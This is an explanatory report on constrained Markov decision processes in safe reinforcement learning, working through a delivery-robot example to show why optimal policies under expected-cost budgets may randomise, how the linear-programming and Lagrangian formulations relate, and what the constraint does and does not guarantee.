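# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning: randomised optimal policies, constraints that hold only from some states, and guarantees that begin at deployment

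## What a constrained MDP is and what its constraint promises

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which a decision maker tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping another quantity, the cost, under a fixed limit. The model comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as networks, queues and inventories. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns what to do by trying actions and receiving rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on collisions, overheating, drug doses or anything else the designer wants to keep rare.

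### The ordinary Markov decision process

Without the limit, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). At every step the agent is in some state *s*, for instance a position and a battery level, and picks an action *a*. The next state is random, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (this is what "Markov" refers to). The agent also receives a numerical reward *r*(*s*, *a*). An episode is one run from beginning to end. Its first state is drawn from the start distribution, which gives the probability of beginning in each state.

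Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Discounting keeps the total finite when an episode has no end, but it is optional when episodes are short.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probabilities of the actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy, which much of the literature calls "stochastic", chooses its action at random in at least one state. A stationary policy, as the term is used here, depends only on the current state, not on the history or the time, and may be randomised. It helps to check how each original paper uses these terms, because Feinberg and Shwartz warn in *Introduction*,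 the opening chapter of a handbook on MDPs, that authors disagree on whether "stationary" rules out randomising.

The value of a policy π from a state *s* is the total discounted reward that it earns on average when the episode begins there:

V(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ], with *s*₀ = *s*.

The E stands for expectation, which is the average over all the ways the episode could go, weighted by probability. Averaging V(*s*) over the start distribution gives a single number for the whole policy, J(π).

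An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is optimal for every start distribution (Szepesvári, 2020, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*), so it can be solved without considering where episodes begin. Once a constraint is added, the best policy can depend on the start distribution.

### Adding a cost and a budget

A constrained MDP has everything above and, in addition, a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), a number charged for unsafe events, and a budget *d*. The expected total cost of a policy has the same form as its reward:

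C(π) = E[ *c*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ *c*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² *c*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ],

where the first state again comes from the start distribution. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ *d*.

The inequality on the right is the expected-cost constraint, and a policy that satisfies it is feasible. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Some authors reverse the signs and, equivalently, require a second reward to stay above a floor. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the cost have its own discount factor. They attribute this formulation's popularity to its similarity to the reward: when both discount factors are equal, the value of reward plus a multiple of cost is the reward's value plus the same multiple of the cost's value, so many methods developed for rewards also work with the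 constraint.

The meaning of *d* depends on what *c* counts. If *c* is 1 for each collision and there is no discounting, C(π) is the expected number of collisions per episode, and the probability of any collision cannot exceed it (Wachi and colleagues use the same inequality for visits to unsafe states). With discounting, neither holds, because later collisions count for less. A discount factor chosen for convenience can therefore loosen a safety limit considerably. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the discounted total, so a policy could crash at that step in 27% of its episodes and still meet a budget of 0.1.

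### A delivery robot

The rest of this report uses an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A delivery robot starts on a calm street A or a busy street B, each with probability 0.5. It chooses once whether to drive fast or slow, and then the episode ends. A collision has a cost of 1 and no collision has a cost of 0, so an action's expected cost is its collision probability. The budget is 0.1.

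| Street | Action | Reward | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (calm) | fast | 10 | 0.02 |
| A (calm) | slow | 6 | 0 |
| B (busy) | fast | 10 | 0.4 |
| B (busy) | slow | 4 | 0 |

Driving fast on both streets earns 10, the maximum, but has a collision probability of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.21, more than twice the budget. Driving fast on A and slow on B earns 7 and has a collision probability of 0.01, so it is feasible but leaves most of the budget unused.

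### Why a budget and not a penalty

Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for each collision, gives an ordinary MDP. The designer then has to choose the penalty without knowing what collision rate it will produce. With a penalty of *w* per collision, driving fast on B is worth 10 − 0.4*w* and driving slowly is worth 4, so the robot drives fast there whenever *w* is below 15. On A, the same calculation gives a threshold of 200. A penalty of 14 therefore produces a collision probability of 0.21, and a penalty of 16 produces 0.01. A designer who wants at most one collision in ten deliveries has to solve the problem with one penalty, check the collision rate, and try another.

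Even if she finds the right penalty, it can become wrong when the reward changes. Suppose she settles on 20, and the firm then doubles the pay for fast delivery from 10 to 20. Fast driving on B is now worth 20 − 8 = 12 after the penalty, while slow driving is still worth 4, so the collision probability jumps from 0.01 to 0.21, although nobody has changed their mind about safety. A penalty is an exchange rate between harm and reward, so it has to be adjusted whenever the reward changes. A budget of 0.1 would have needed no adjustment because it is set in units of harm.

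(If the harm really does have a price, say a repair bill that the firm pays and nothing else, then the penalty is the better model and the budget is the arbitrary number.)

This is part of a wider dispute over Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Szepesvári thinks people's problems are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. His examples are a self-driving car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and a government that wants to slow a virus and keep the economy going. He concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for any problem with constraints of this kind, because merging the rewards into one is not enough to solve it, even at the ideal exchange rate between them. The reason involves randomised policies.

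### Where the formulation came from

Researchers have studied MDPs since the 1950s. According to Feinberg and Shwartz, most work until the early 1980s dealt with optimality equations and the methods for solving them. Both fall under dynamic programming, which works out the value of each later state and uses those values to choose the current action. Applied directly, dynamic programming needs one suitable objective. It usually fails when the aim is to optimise one quantity under limits on others, and linear or convex programming is a more natural tool for those problems. Problems with several criteria became a large part of MDP research in the two decades after the early 1980s.

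Communication networks were one source of such limits. Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes how separate telephone, data and cable television networks merged into ones that carried voice, video and data together, each with its own requirements on delay, loss and throughput. Under one standard, ATM (asynchronous transfer mode), a user could get a contract that guaranteed bounds on these quantities for the whole session, as long as the user's traffic kept to the agreed terms. An engineer bound by such a contract has to meet those bounds and doesn't need to decide how much throughput a lost packet is worth.

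The standard reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which sets out a unified theory for a single controller with several objectives, who minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 operations-research paper, had already maximised one discounted reward under several inequality constraints on others, so Kushwaha and colleagues slightly overstate the book's role when they credit it with introducing the framework. Reinforcement learning adopted the model later. Szepesvári names Vivek Borkar, who published a learning algorithm for constrained MDPs in 2005, as a pioneer. In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization, one of several well-known methods built on the expected-cost constraint.

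### Reading the inequality

It is easy to read too much into the constraint C(π) ≤ *d*, mostly because its expectation averages over three sources of randomness at once.

A robot that always drives slowly on street A and tosses a fair coin on street B, driving fast on heads and slowly on tails, illustrates the averaging. This is a poor policy, since it earns 6.5 and driving fast on A and slowly on B earns 7. On street B, the robot collides with probability 0.4 on heads, which is already an average over random traffic, and never collides on tails, so its collision probability averaged over the coin is 0.2. From street A the probability is 0, so the average over the two starts is 0.1, which meets the budget exactly.

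This policy satisfies the limit of 0.1 even though robots starting on street B collide twice as often as that, and four times as often when the coin lands heads. The limit applies only to the final average, not to the separate figures for each street and coin result that go into it.

The constraint does not apply to any single run either. A delivery has a cost of 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. With an expected cost of 0.1, the policy leads to about 100 collisions over 1,000 independent deliveries, and chance will usually put the count between 80 and 120. In longer episodes, where costs add up, the expected cost also doesn't show how the harm is spread across episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of a thousand, and no cost in the rest, has an expected cost of 0.1, the same as a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every tenth episode.

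The one exception is when the budget is zero and costs are never negative, because the average can then be zero only if the cost is zero in every run, apart from runs of total probability zero. For any budget above zero, limiting the cost of each run is a separate and stricter requirement called the almost-sure constraint, which Wachi and colleagues list among seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. With a budget of 0.1, the almost-sure constraint would forbid the robot to drive fast anywhere.

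### What the promise assumes

Even the modest guarantee that the average stays within budget is a theorem about a model, and it holds on real streets only under conditions that the inequality does not include.

The cost function has to measure the harm the designer wants to limit. In the example, a scraped wing mirror and an injured cyclist both cost 1, and a near miss costs 0. If fast collisions on B are the ones that injure people, a policy can keep the collision rate at 0.1 and still do far more damage than its designer expected. A solver can't detect this, since it takes the cost function as given. Choosing the cost function is probably the weakest part of the method in practice, and the mathematics of constrained MDPs helps little with it. Kushwaha and colleagues treat specifying rewards as a separate, complementary problem, and cost functions need to be specified with the same care.

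The environment has to match the model. If fast driving on B leads to a collision with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the coin-tossing policy has an expected cost of 0.15. The start distribution also has to match, which may be easier to overlook. If 80% of deliveries begin on B, with traffic and robot unchanged, the expected cost rises from 0.1 to 0.16. Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the start distribution. So if we know an old policy's expected cost from each state, we can check the policy against a new start distribution by averaging those costs with the new weights.

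Finding the best policy for the new starts is harder. A policy that is optimal for one start distribution may not be optimal for another, so in principle the operator has to solve the problem again. From the solution for the old start distribution, Tercan and Ozay compute an upper bound on the reward that any feasible policy could earn under the new distribution. If the old policy is still feasible and earns nearly that much, the operator can keep it rather than solve again. In their numerical comparison, the tightest of their three bounds was also one that requires solving the constrained MDP only once.

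The deployed policy has to be the one that was solved for. If the firm's engineers replace the coin toss with a rule to drive fast on B every time, the expected cost doubles to 0.2. A well-meant change, such as adding a safety filter, also matters. A safety filter intercepts the agent's actions and modifies those it classifies as dangerous, and Szepesvári describes the environment together with the filter as a new environment. Adding a filter afterwards may well make the robot safer, but the reward and cost calculated beforehand no longer apply.

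The guarantee also requires that a feasible policy exists. One does in this example, because the robot can always drive slowly. In larger problems a feasible policy may not exist, and this is more likely from some states than from others.

### Three consequences

Because the limit is on an average, a policy can do better by randomising its actions. The two deterministic policies computed above, fast everywhere and fast only on A, give averages of 0.21 and 0.01, one above the budget and one below it. The best policy for the robot always drives fast on A and chooses at random whether to drive fast on B. This policy needs a source of randomness when it runs, and someone must be willing to defend letting the robot sometimes take a 0.4 risk of collision at random.

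Because the constraint averages over starting states, safe states can offset dangerous ones. The coin-tossing robot collides with probability 0.2 on B and meets its budget of 0.1 only because it never collides on A. Anyone who wants the limit to hold on B has to find out where it fails and then impose a stronger constraint.

The inequality C(π) ≤ *d* also applies only to the finished policy. An agent that learns by trial and error runs many policies before that one, and the inequality doesn't limit them. Kushwaha and colleagues, however, define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment". The table of methods that Wachi and colleagues compiled in 2024 includes 18 that learn by interacting with their environment under the expected-cost constraint. It lists no theoretical safety guarantee for 12 of them, a guarantee only after convergence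 for five, and a guarantee that also covers training for one, called DOPE.

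## Solving a constrained MDP, and why the best policy may randomise

A constrained MDP with known transition probabilities and finitely many states and actions is equivalent to a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Lasserre traces the use of linear programs for ordinary MDPs to De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne in the early 1960s. With a constraint, dynamic programming no longer works directly, because it would choose the delivery robot's action on street B without accounting for how much of the budget street A uses. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) uses a linear program for a related reason, which is that the best policy may have to randomise, and working backwards from the last step then no longer finds it.

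### Counting visits

The obvious variables for the program would be the policy's action probabilities, but the expected cost of a long episode is not linear in them. An action at one step changes the chances of reaching later states, so probabilities from different states multiply together. The standard way round this is to optimise over visits. The occupancy measure of a policy π assigns to each pair of state and action the number

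x(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) [ P(*s*₀ = *s*, *a*₀ = *a*) + γ P(*s*₁ = *s*, *a*₁ = *a*) + γ² P(*s*₂ = *s*, *a*₂ = *a*) + … ].

Each P is the probability that the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a* at that step, and it is discounted as a reward would be. The factor 1 − γ makes the values of x(*s*, *a*) add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, so x(*s*, *a*) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on that pair.

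Reward and cost are both linear in these shares. One can total the reward of a policy step by step, or go through the pairs and multiply what each one pays by how often it comes up, and the result is the same:

J(π) = Σ x(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*) / (1 − γ) and C(π) = Σ x(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*) / (1 − γ).

The division by 1 − γ is easy to forget. Kushwaha and colleagues include the factor 1 − γ in their definition of x, but then write the expected total cost as Σ x(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*), without dividing by it. At γ = 0.99, solving their program as written with a budget of 0.1 could give a policy whose true discounted cost is 10. Lecture notes titled *Linear programming formulation* leave the factor out everywhere, which works equally well.

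### The linear program

Most lists of non-negative numbers are not the occupancy measure of any policy, because the agent can only spend time in a state if it starts there or arrives from somewhere. Writing μ(*s*) for the probability of starting in *s*, and P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) for the probability of moving to *s* after action *a*′ in *s*′, the shares have to satisfy one flow equation for each state *s*:

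Σₐ x(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) μ(*s*) + γ Σ P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) x(*s*′, *a*′).

The left side is the share of time in *s*. The right side adds up the starts in *s* and the arrivals from every pair (*s*′, *a*′). Conversely, any non-negative solution of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the constrained MDP becomes:

maximise Σ x(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)
subject to the flow equations, Σ x(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ (1 − γ) *d*, and x(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0 for every pair.

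A second cost with its own budget adds one more inequality. From the solution, the probability of action *a* in state *s* is that action's share of the time spent in *s*:

π(*a* | *s*) = x(*s*, *a*) / Σ_b x(*s*, *b*).

In a state with a total of zero the formula gives nothing, and any action will do, since the policy never goes there. (That is true of the model. If the model may be wrong, a cautious engineer would still pick a safe action for such states.)

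The linear program has one variable for each state-action pair, and known algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size. The number of states is usually the obstacle, since ten sensors with ten readings each already give ten billion states. The program also takes the transition probabilities as given, although it can serve as the basis of a learning method, as in *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024).

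### Why a memoryless policy is enough

The formula for π(*a* | *s*) always produces a stationary policy, while the original problem allowed policies that use the whole history and the time. With discounting, restricting the problem to stationary policies does not worsen the optimal value. Szepesvári proves this in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* and credits the result to Altman's book.

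Take any policy π, however complicated its use of the past, and compute its occupancy measure x. Let y(*s*) be its total share of time in *s*, and let π′ be the stationary policy that the formula reads off from x. The visits of π satisfy the flow equations, because the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever made the agent choose that action. Now replace x(*s*′, *a*′) in those equations by y(*s*′) π′(*a*′ | *s*′), which is the same number. The result is a set of linear equations for y that involves only π′:

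y(*s*) = (1 − γ) μ(*s*) + γ Σ y(*s*′) P′(*s* | *s*′),

where P′(*s* | *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s*′ to *s* under π′. The time shares of π′ itself satisfy the same equations. Because γ is below 1, the equations have only one solution, so π and π′ spend the same share of time in every state. They therefore have the same occupancy measure, the same expected reward and the same expected cost.

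Suppose the robot makes deliveries without end, each starting on A or B with probability 0.5, with γ = 0.9 from one delivery to the next. It drives fast on B if the first delivery starts there, and slowly on B after that. The pair (B, fast) then has a share of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, out of 0.5 for street B as a whole, so the equivalent stationary policy drives fast on B with probability 0.1. Both policies have a discounted expected number of collisions on B of 0.2. They are equivalent under the theorem because it concerns only discounted totals, even though the original policy takes all of the risk on the first delivery while the stationary policy spreads it over all deliveries.

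The proof uses a single occupancy measure for reward and cost, so it needs a single discount factor. If the cost has its own discount factor, as Wachi and colleagues allow, a stationary policy that matches another policy's reward need not match its cost. For models with several discount factors, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves the weaker result that some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic from a certain step onward, though before that step it may depend on the time and randomise. Checking whether a feasible policy exists can also become much harder. Szepesvári cites a theorem of Feinberg's that the check is NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast on every case) when a model has *m* states and 2*m* − 1 constraints, all with different discount factors.

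Without discounting, the result can fail. For example, an idle machine may switch on at any step, after which it runs for ever. Running earns 1 per step and costs 1 per step, and the long-run average cost may be at most 0.5. A stationary policy that switches on with any positive probability eventually does so, which makes its average cost 1. The only feasible stationary policy therefore stays idle and earns nothing. A policy that switches on at the first step with probability 0.5, and otherwise never does, has an average reward and an average cost of 0.5, but it is not stationary because its choice depends on the step. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* covers the general case, in which the long-run behaviour can settle into separate groups of states and the optimal policy is randomised and not stationary.

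When episodes have a fixed length, the best action may depend on how many steps remain. The 2020 paper on finite-horizon MDPs therefore counts visits separately for each step, and its linear program gives one set of action probabilities per step.

### The robot's best policy

The original delivery robot decides once per episode, which corresponds to γ = 0, so the factor 1 − γ is 1. Its linear program has four variables:

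maximise 10 x(A, fast) + 6 x(A, slow) + 10 x(B, fast) + 4 x(B, slow)
subject to x(A, fast) + x(A, slow) = 0.5,
x(B, fast) + x(B, slow) = 0.5,
0.02 x(A, fast) + 0.4 x(B, fast) ≤ 0.1,
and no variable below zero.

The problem is small enough to solve by hand. Fast driving gains 200 in reward per expected collision on A and 15 on B, which are the penalty thresholds from the first section, so the collision budget should go to A first. Always driving fast on A sets x(A, fast) to 0.5 and uses 0.01 of the 0.1 budget. The remaining 0.09 allows x(B, fast) = 0.09 / 0.4 = 0.225, which leaves x(B, slow) = 0.275.

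The best policy thus always drives fast on A and drives fast on B with probability 0.225 / 0.5 = 0.45. It earns 5 + 2.25 + 1.1 = 8.35, and its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.09, exactly 0.1. The best deterministic policy within the budget earns 7.

The robot uses the coin to earn the extra 1.35 in reward. Always driving slowly on B would be safer and would also satisfy the constraint.

### How many states need a coin

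A general rule about linear programs explains why three of the robot's four variables are positive at the optimum. Such a program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of allowed points, and at a corner there are at most as many positive variables as constraints (not counting the requirement that variables are nonnegative). A constrained MDP with *n* states and *K* budgets has *n* + *K* constraints. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one action with a positive share, which leaves at most *K* positive variables for extra actions. If the policy never visits some state, that state's flow equation and variables drop out of the count, and the limit is still *K*.

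The extra actions can be spread over *K* different states, with two actions in each, or several of them can be in one state. With one budget, the policy randomises in at most one state, where it chooses between two actions.

Geometrically, the occupancy measures that satisfy the flow equations form a square, since x(A, fast) and x(B, fast) can each lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The corners of the square are the robot's four deterministic policies. The budget cuts off the two corners at which the robot always drives fast on B. The best remaining point is where the cut crosses the edge between "fast only on A" and "fast everywhere", 45% of the way from the former to the latter. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) proves a much more general version, for undiscounted total costs and state spaces that may be continuous. Every corner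 with finite occupancy comes from a deterministic stationary policy, and under mild conditions the solution with *J* constraints mixes the occupancy measures of at most *J* + 1 such policies.

Researchers arrived at these limits over about a decade, and their results differ mainly in what they assume. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied a single constraint, with reward and cost both taken as long-run averages. They assume finitely many states, including one that the system can reach from every other state under every deterministic stationary policy. That rules out the machine that can never switch off. They also assume that the unconstrained optimum exceeds the budget and that some deterministic policy stays strictly below it. The best policy is then either deterministic or a mix of two deterministic policies, chosen between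 at every step by flipping a biased coin. Those two policies could differ in many states, but in a note added in proof Beutler and Ross reported that randomising in one state is enough.

Keith Ross extended the work to *K* constraints on long-run averages in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989). He assumes finitely many states and actions, and that under every deterministic policy the system ends up in a single group of states to which it keeps returning. Under these assumptions, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most *K* states, and a linear program finds it. Vivek Borkar's *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends this bound to countably many states under very general conditions.

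Discounted problems need no assumptions about which states can be reached from which others. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with *M* constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most *M* more actions than a deterministic one. Their result allows countably many states, provided that a feasible policy exists and the transitions and rewards satisfy continuity conditions. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) likewise obtains its optimal policy from a corner solution in continuous time.

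Limiting the number of randomising states does not limit how often the agent randomises, because it may return to even a single such state endlessly and toss a coin each time. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore also proved that some other optimal policy stops randomising after a certain step and is deterministic and stationary from then on. Randomising adds at most *M* actions to this policy, and changing over time adds at most *M* more.

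For continuous state spaces and long-run average costs, González-Hernández and Villarreal (2009), in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, show that a combination of at most *m* + 1 deterministic policies is optimal under *m* constraints. But this doesn't limit the number of states in which those policies can differ. The result also lets the controller choose the start distribution along with the policy, which a delivery firm cannot do.

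Kushwaha and colleagues state the theorem for finite models more loosely, and credit it to Altman. In their version, an optimal policy can be deterministic in "all but possibly a measure-zero set of states". If the measure is the share of time that the policy spends in each state, this is wrong. Randomising in a state with a zero share could not affect the reward or the cost, and the robot spends half its time on B. The correct exception is a set of at most *K* states, which may be among the most visited. They also write that the optimal policy may have to randomise if there are multiple constraints, but the robot has to randomise with only one.

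The count does carry over to some other objectives. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) maximises an average over one tail of the rewards instead of the mean. Its linear program has at most two more constraints than there are states. One additional variable is always positive and accounts for one of those two constraints, so the policy randomises in at most one state. The argument relies on the assumption that every policy keeps visiting every state.

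### The price of a collision

The fixed penalty from the delivery example has a more careful relative, the Lagrange multiplier λ. It is the price, in reward, put on one unit of cost so that the constraint can move into the objective. For a given λ ≥ 0, the problem is to maximise

J(π) − λ (C(π) − *d*)

over all policies, with no constraint. Since λ*d* is a constant, this is an ordinary MDP with reward *r* − λ*c*. Call its maximum g(λ).

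For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on the reward of the best feasible policy, because a feasible policy has C(π) ≤ *d* and the extra term cannot lower its score. The tightest of these bounds is the lowest value of g(λ). For the robot, when λ is at most 15, the maximising policy drives fast everywhere and g(λ) = 10 − 0.11λ. From 15 to 200, it drives fast only on A and g(λ) = 7 + 0.09λ. The bound is 8.9 at λ = 10 and 8.8 at λ = 20. It is lowest where the two lines meet, at λ = 15, where it is 8.35 and exactly equals the reward of the best feasible policy.

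That the lowest bound equals the optimum is called strong duality. In finite problems it follows from the theory of linear programs and requires only that a feasible policy exists. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual of the constrained MDP has a variable V(*s*) for each state and one variable λ for the budget:

minimise Σ μ(*s*) V(*s*) + λ*d*
subject to V(*s*) ≥ *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ *c*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′) for every pair, and λ ≥ 0.

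At the optimum, V(*s*) is the value of starting in *s* when each unit of cost is penalised by λ. For the robot, V(A) = 9.7 and V(B) = 4, which average 6.85, and adding 15 × 0.1 gives 8.35 again. Altman (1998) studied the Lagrangian approach and a dual program for countably many states and total expected cost, with discounted cost as a special case.

The optimal λ is also the rate at which the maximum reward increases with the budget. If the firm raised the budget from 0.1 to 0.11, the robot could drive fast on B half the time and earn 8.5. That is 0.15 more reward for 0.01 more budget, a rate of 15 per unit.

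With infinitely many actions, the right Lagrange multiplier may not exist. Beutler and Ross allow a continuum of actions, and they left unresolved one case in which the budget equals the lowest cost any deterministic policy can reach and no finite multiplier brings the cost down to it. Suppose a system has one state and its action is any number *a* between 0 and 1, with reward *a*, cost *a*² and a budget of zero. Only *a* = 0 is feasible. But with a multiplier of 100, *a* = 0.005 earns a reward of 0.005 and a penalty of only 0.0025, so it beats *a* = 0. At any higher multiplier, some smaller positive *a* also beats it. The upper bounds get arbitrarily close to the true optimum of zero, but no finite multiplier attains it.

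### Why the right price does not pick the right policy

With a Lagrange multiplier of 15, driving fast and driving slowly on B are both worth 4 after the penalty, while on A driving fast is worth 9.7 and driving slowly is worth 6. "Fast everywhere" and "fast only on A" therefore both maximise the penalised reward, as does every random mixture of the two. Neither solves the constrained problem, because "fast everywhere" exceeds the budget and "fast only on A" earns 7, when a policy within the budget can earn 8.35.

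Beutler and Ross prove a condition that shows what is missing. A policy *f* solves the constrained problem if it maximises the priced reward for some λ ≥ 0 and also spends the budget exactly. The proof is short and works for discounted totals as well as for their long-run averages. For any feasible policy π, the first property gives

J(*f*) − λ*d* ≥ J(π) − λ C(π), and so J(*f*) ≥ J(π) + λ (*d* − C(π)) ≥ J(π).

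An agent that maximises the penalised reward has the first property but need not have the second, because the tied policies all score the same.

The tie also explains why randomising in one state is enough. If we change the policy that exceeds the budget into the lower-cost one, one state at a time, every policy along the way still maximises the reward minus the weighted cost. At some point, changing the action in a single state brings the cost from above the budget to at or below it. Randomising in that state alone, with the right probability, meets the budget exactly. Finding that probability takes some care in longer problems. Beutler and Ross warn that tossing a coin at every step does not simply average the long-run behaviour of the two policies, because it also changes which states the system visits. The linear program avoids this difficulty because its solution already includes how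 often each state is visited.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move with probability one third, every strategy gives her expected winnings of zero. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her. The uniform strategy is the only one he can't exploit. In the constrained MDP, Alice chooses the policy and Bob sets the price. If the robot always drives fast on B, Bob gains by raising the price above 15. If it always drives slowly there, he gains by lowering it. A probability of 0.45 is the only one at which he can't gain by changing the price.

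### Can a single reward replace the constraint?

If a designer drops the constraint and gives the robot the reward *r* − 15*c*, where 15 is the Lagrange multiplier, what the robot does on B depends on how the software breaks ties. A rounding error in the multiplier can move the collision probability from 0.01 to 0.21.

Replacing the constraint with a different reward function does not work, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. If some reward function on the same states and actions makes the 0.45 policy optimal, it also makes at least one deterministic policy optimal, but no deterministic policy solves the robot's constrained problem. Szepesvári concludes from this that one cannot recast constrained MDPs as ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions. The argument does not, however, rule out an ordinary MDP with a richer state, such as one that also records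 how much of the budget is left.

AlSaqabi (2026), in *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors*, schedules when roadside radio units at four intersections in Kuwait City may sleep to save power. A vehicle that meets a sleeping unit has a 7% chance of a late reply, so a target of 99% punctual replies allows at most 14.3% of vehicles to arrive while a unit is asleep. AlSaqabi found that tuning a multiplier reaches only the corner policies and can leave most of that allowance unused. As a result, the reported energy savings varied by roughly 14 percentage points depending only on how finely he divided the states. Adding a repair step that adjusts the schedule until it reaches the limit brought the variation below 1.7 points.

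A single reward that includes the right penalty for collisions is still useful, because it gives the correct optimal value, 8.35, and the best policy is among those that maximise it. The penalty is enough to work out how well a robot that stays within the budget could do, and how much a looser budget would improve that. Arguably, a designer who really thinks a collision is as bad as losing 15 units of reward has no reason to care which of the tied policies is chosen.

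The reply is correct, but it doesn't help the designer who set a budget. She cares whether there is one collision in a hundred deliveries or 21, but the two score the same under the penalised reward. The penalty of 15 also comes from solving the constrained problem, so somebody has to find it before defining the single reward.

How much this weakens the reward hypothesis depends on how one reads the hypothesis. Szepesvári distinguishes two readings. The strict one is that a single reward function is enough for any problem people want an agent to solve. The other is research advice, that the field progresses fastest by concentrating on problems with a single objective. Constrained MDPs contradict the strict reading, at least when the states and actions stay the same. The advice holds up fairly well, because gradient methods for ordinary MDPs can be adapted to constrained ones by adjusting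 the multiplier during learning instead of fixing it beforehand. Szepesvári still recommends following the advice in moderation.

### When no coin is needed

Changing the robot's budget shows when the best policy randomises and when it doesn't.

| Budget | Best policy | Expected reward | Price of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slow everywhere | 5 | 200 or more |
| between 0 and 0.01 | randomise on A, slow on B | 5 to 7 | 200 |
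| 0.01 | fast on A, slow on B | 7 | 15 to 200 |
| between 0.01 and 0.21 | fast on A, randomise on B | 7 to 10 | 15 |
| 0.21 | fast everywhere | 10 | 0 to 15 |
| above 0.21 | fast everywhere | 10 | 0 |

The last row shows the simplest case, a slack constraint. If the best unconstrained policy stays within the budget, it is also optimal for the constrained problem. The unconstrained problem is an ordinary MDP, so a deterministic policy is enough. It makes sense to check this case first because the check takes only one run of dynamic programming. With several budgets, the limit on extra actions falls by one for each budget that the optimal corner solution does not fully use.

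A deterministic policy is also optimal when the budget falls on a corner, as 0, 0.01 and 0.21 do here. The budget must equal the cost of a deterministic policy that is the best available at that cost. A budget of 0.2 is not a corner, because driving slowly on A and fast on B costs 0.2 but earns only 8. With the same budget, the robot can earn 9.85 by always driving fast on A and driving fast on B with probability 0.95. AlSaqabi summarises Beutler and Ross as showing that a deterministic policy is optimal only when it meets the constraint exactly at a corner, which leaves out the slack case.

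Randomising can also become unnecessary when the environment supplies the randomness. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) considers models in which no single state ever has a positive probability, either as a start or as the next state. Under further conditions on continuity and the size of the rewards, a deterministic stationary policy is optimal in these models. Suppose the robot's state on B included the air temperature to unlimited precision, and that temperature had no effect on collisions. The robot could drive fast whenever the reading fell in a set of values that comes up 45% of the time. This policy is deterministic, since the same reading always leads to the same action, but the robot still drives fast on B in 45% of its deliveries there.

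## Deploying a randomised policy or replacing it with a deterministic one

The delivery firm now has a policy that always drives fast on street A and drives fast on street B with probability 0.45. It can run this policy unchanged, with a new random draw for every delivery on B. It can draw less often, perhaps once for each robot or once for the whole fleet. Or it can run the best deterministic policy within the budget, which earns 7 per delivery instead of 8.35.

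### Answering for a random draw

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári explains why the optimal policy may have to randomise, but he also thinks randomising is "too hard to sell" in many applications. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable, whether anyone can reproduce the outcome and how to explain it. He expects the same problem in engineering applications such as autonomous driving.

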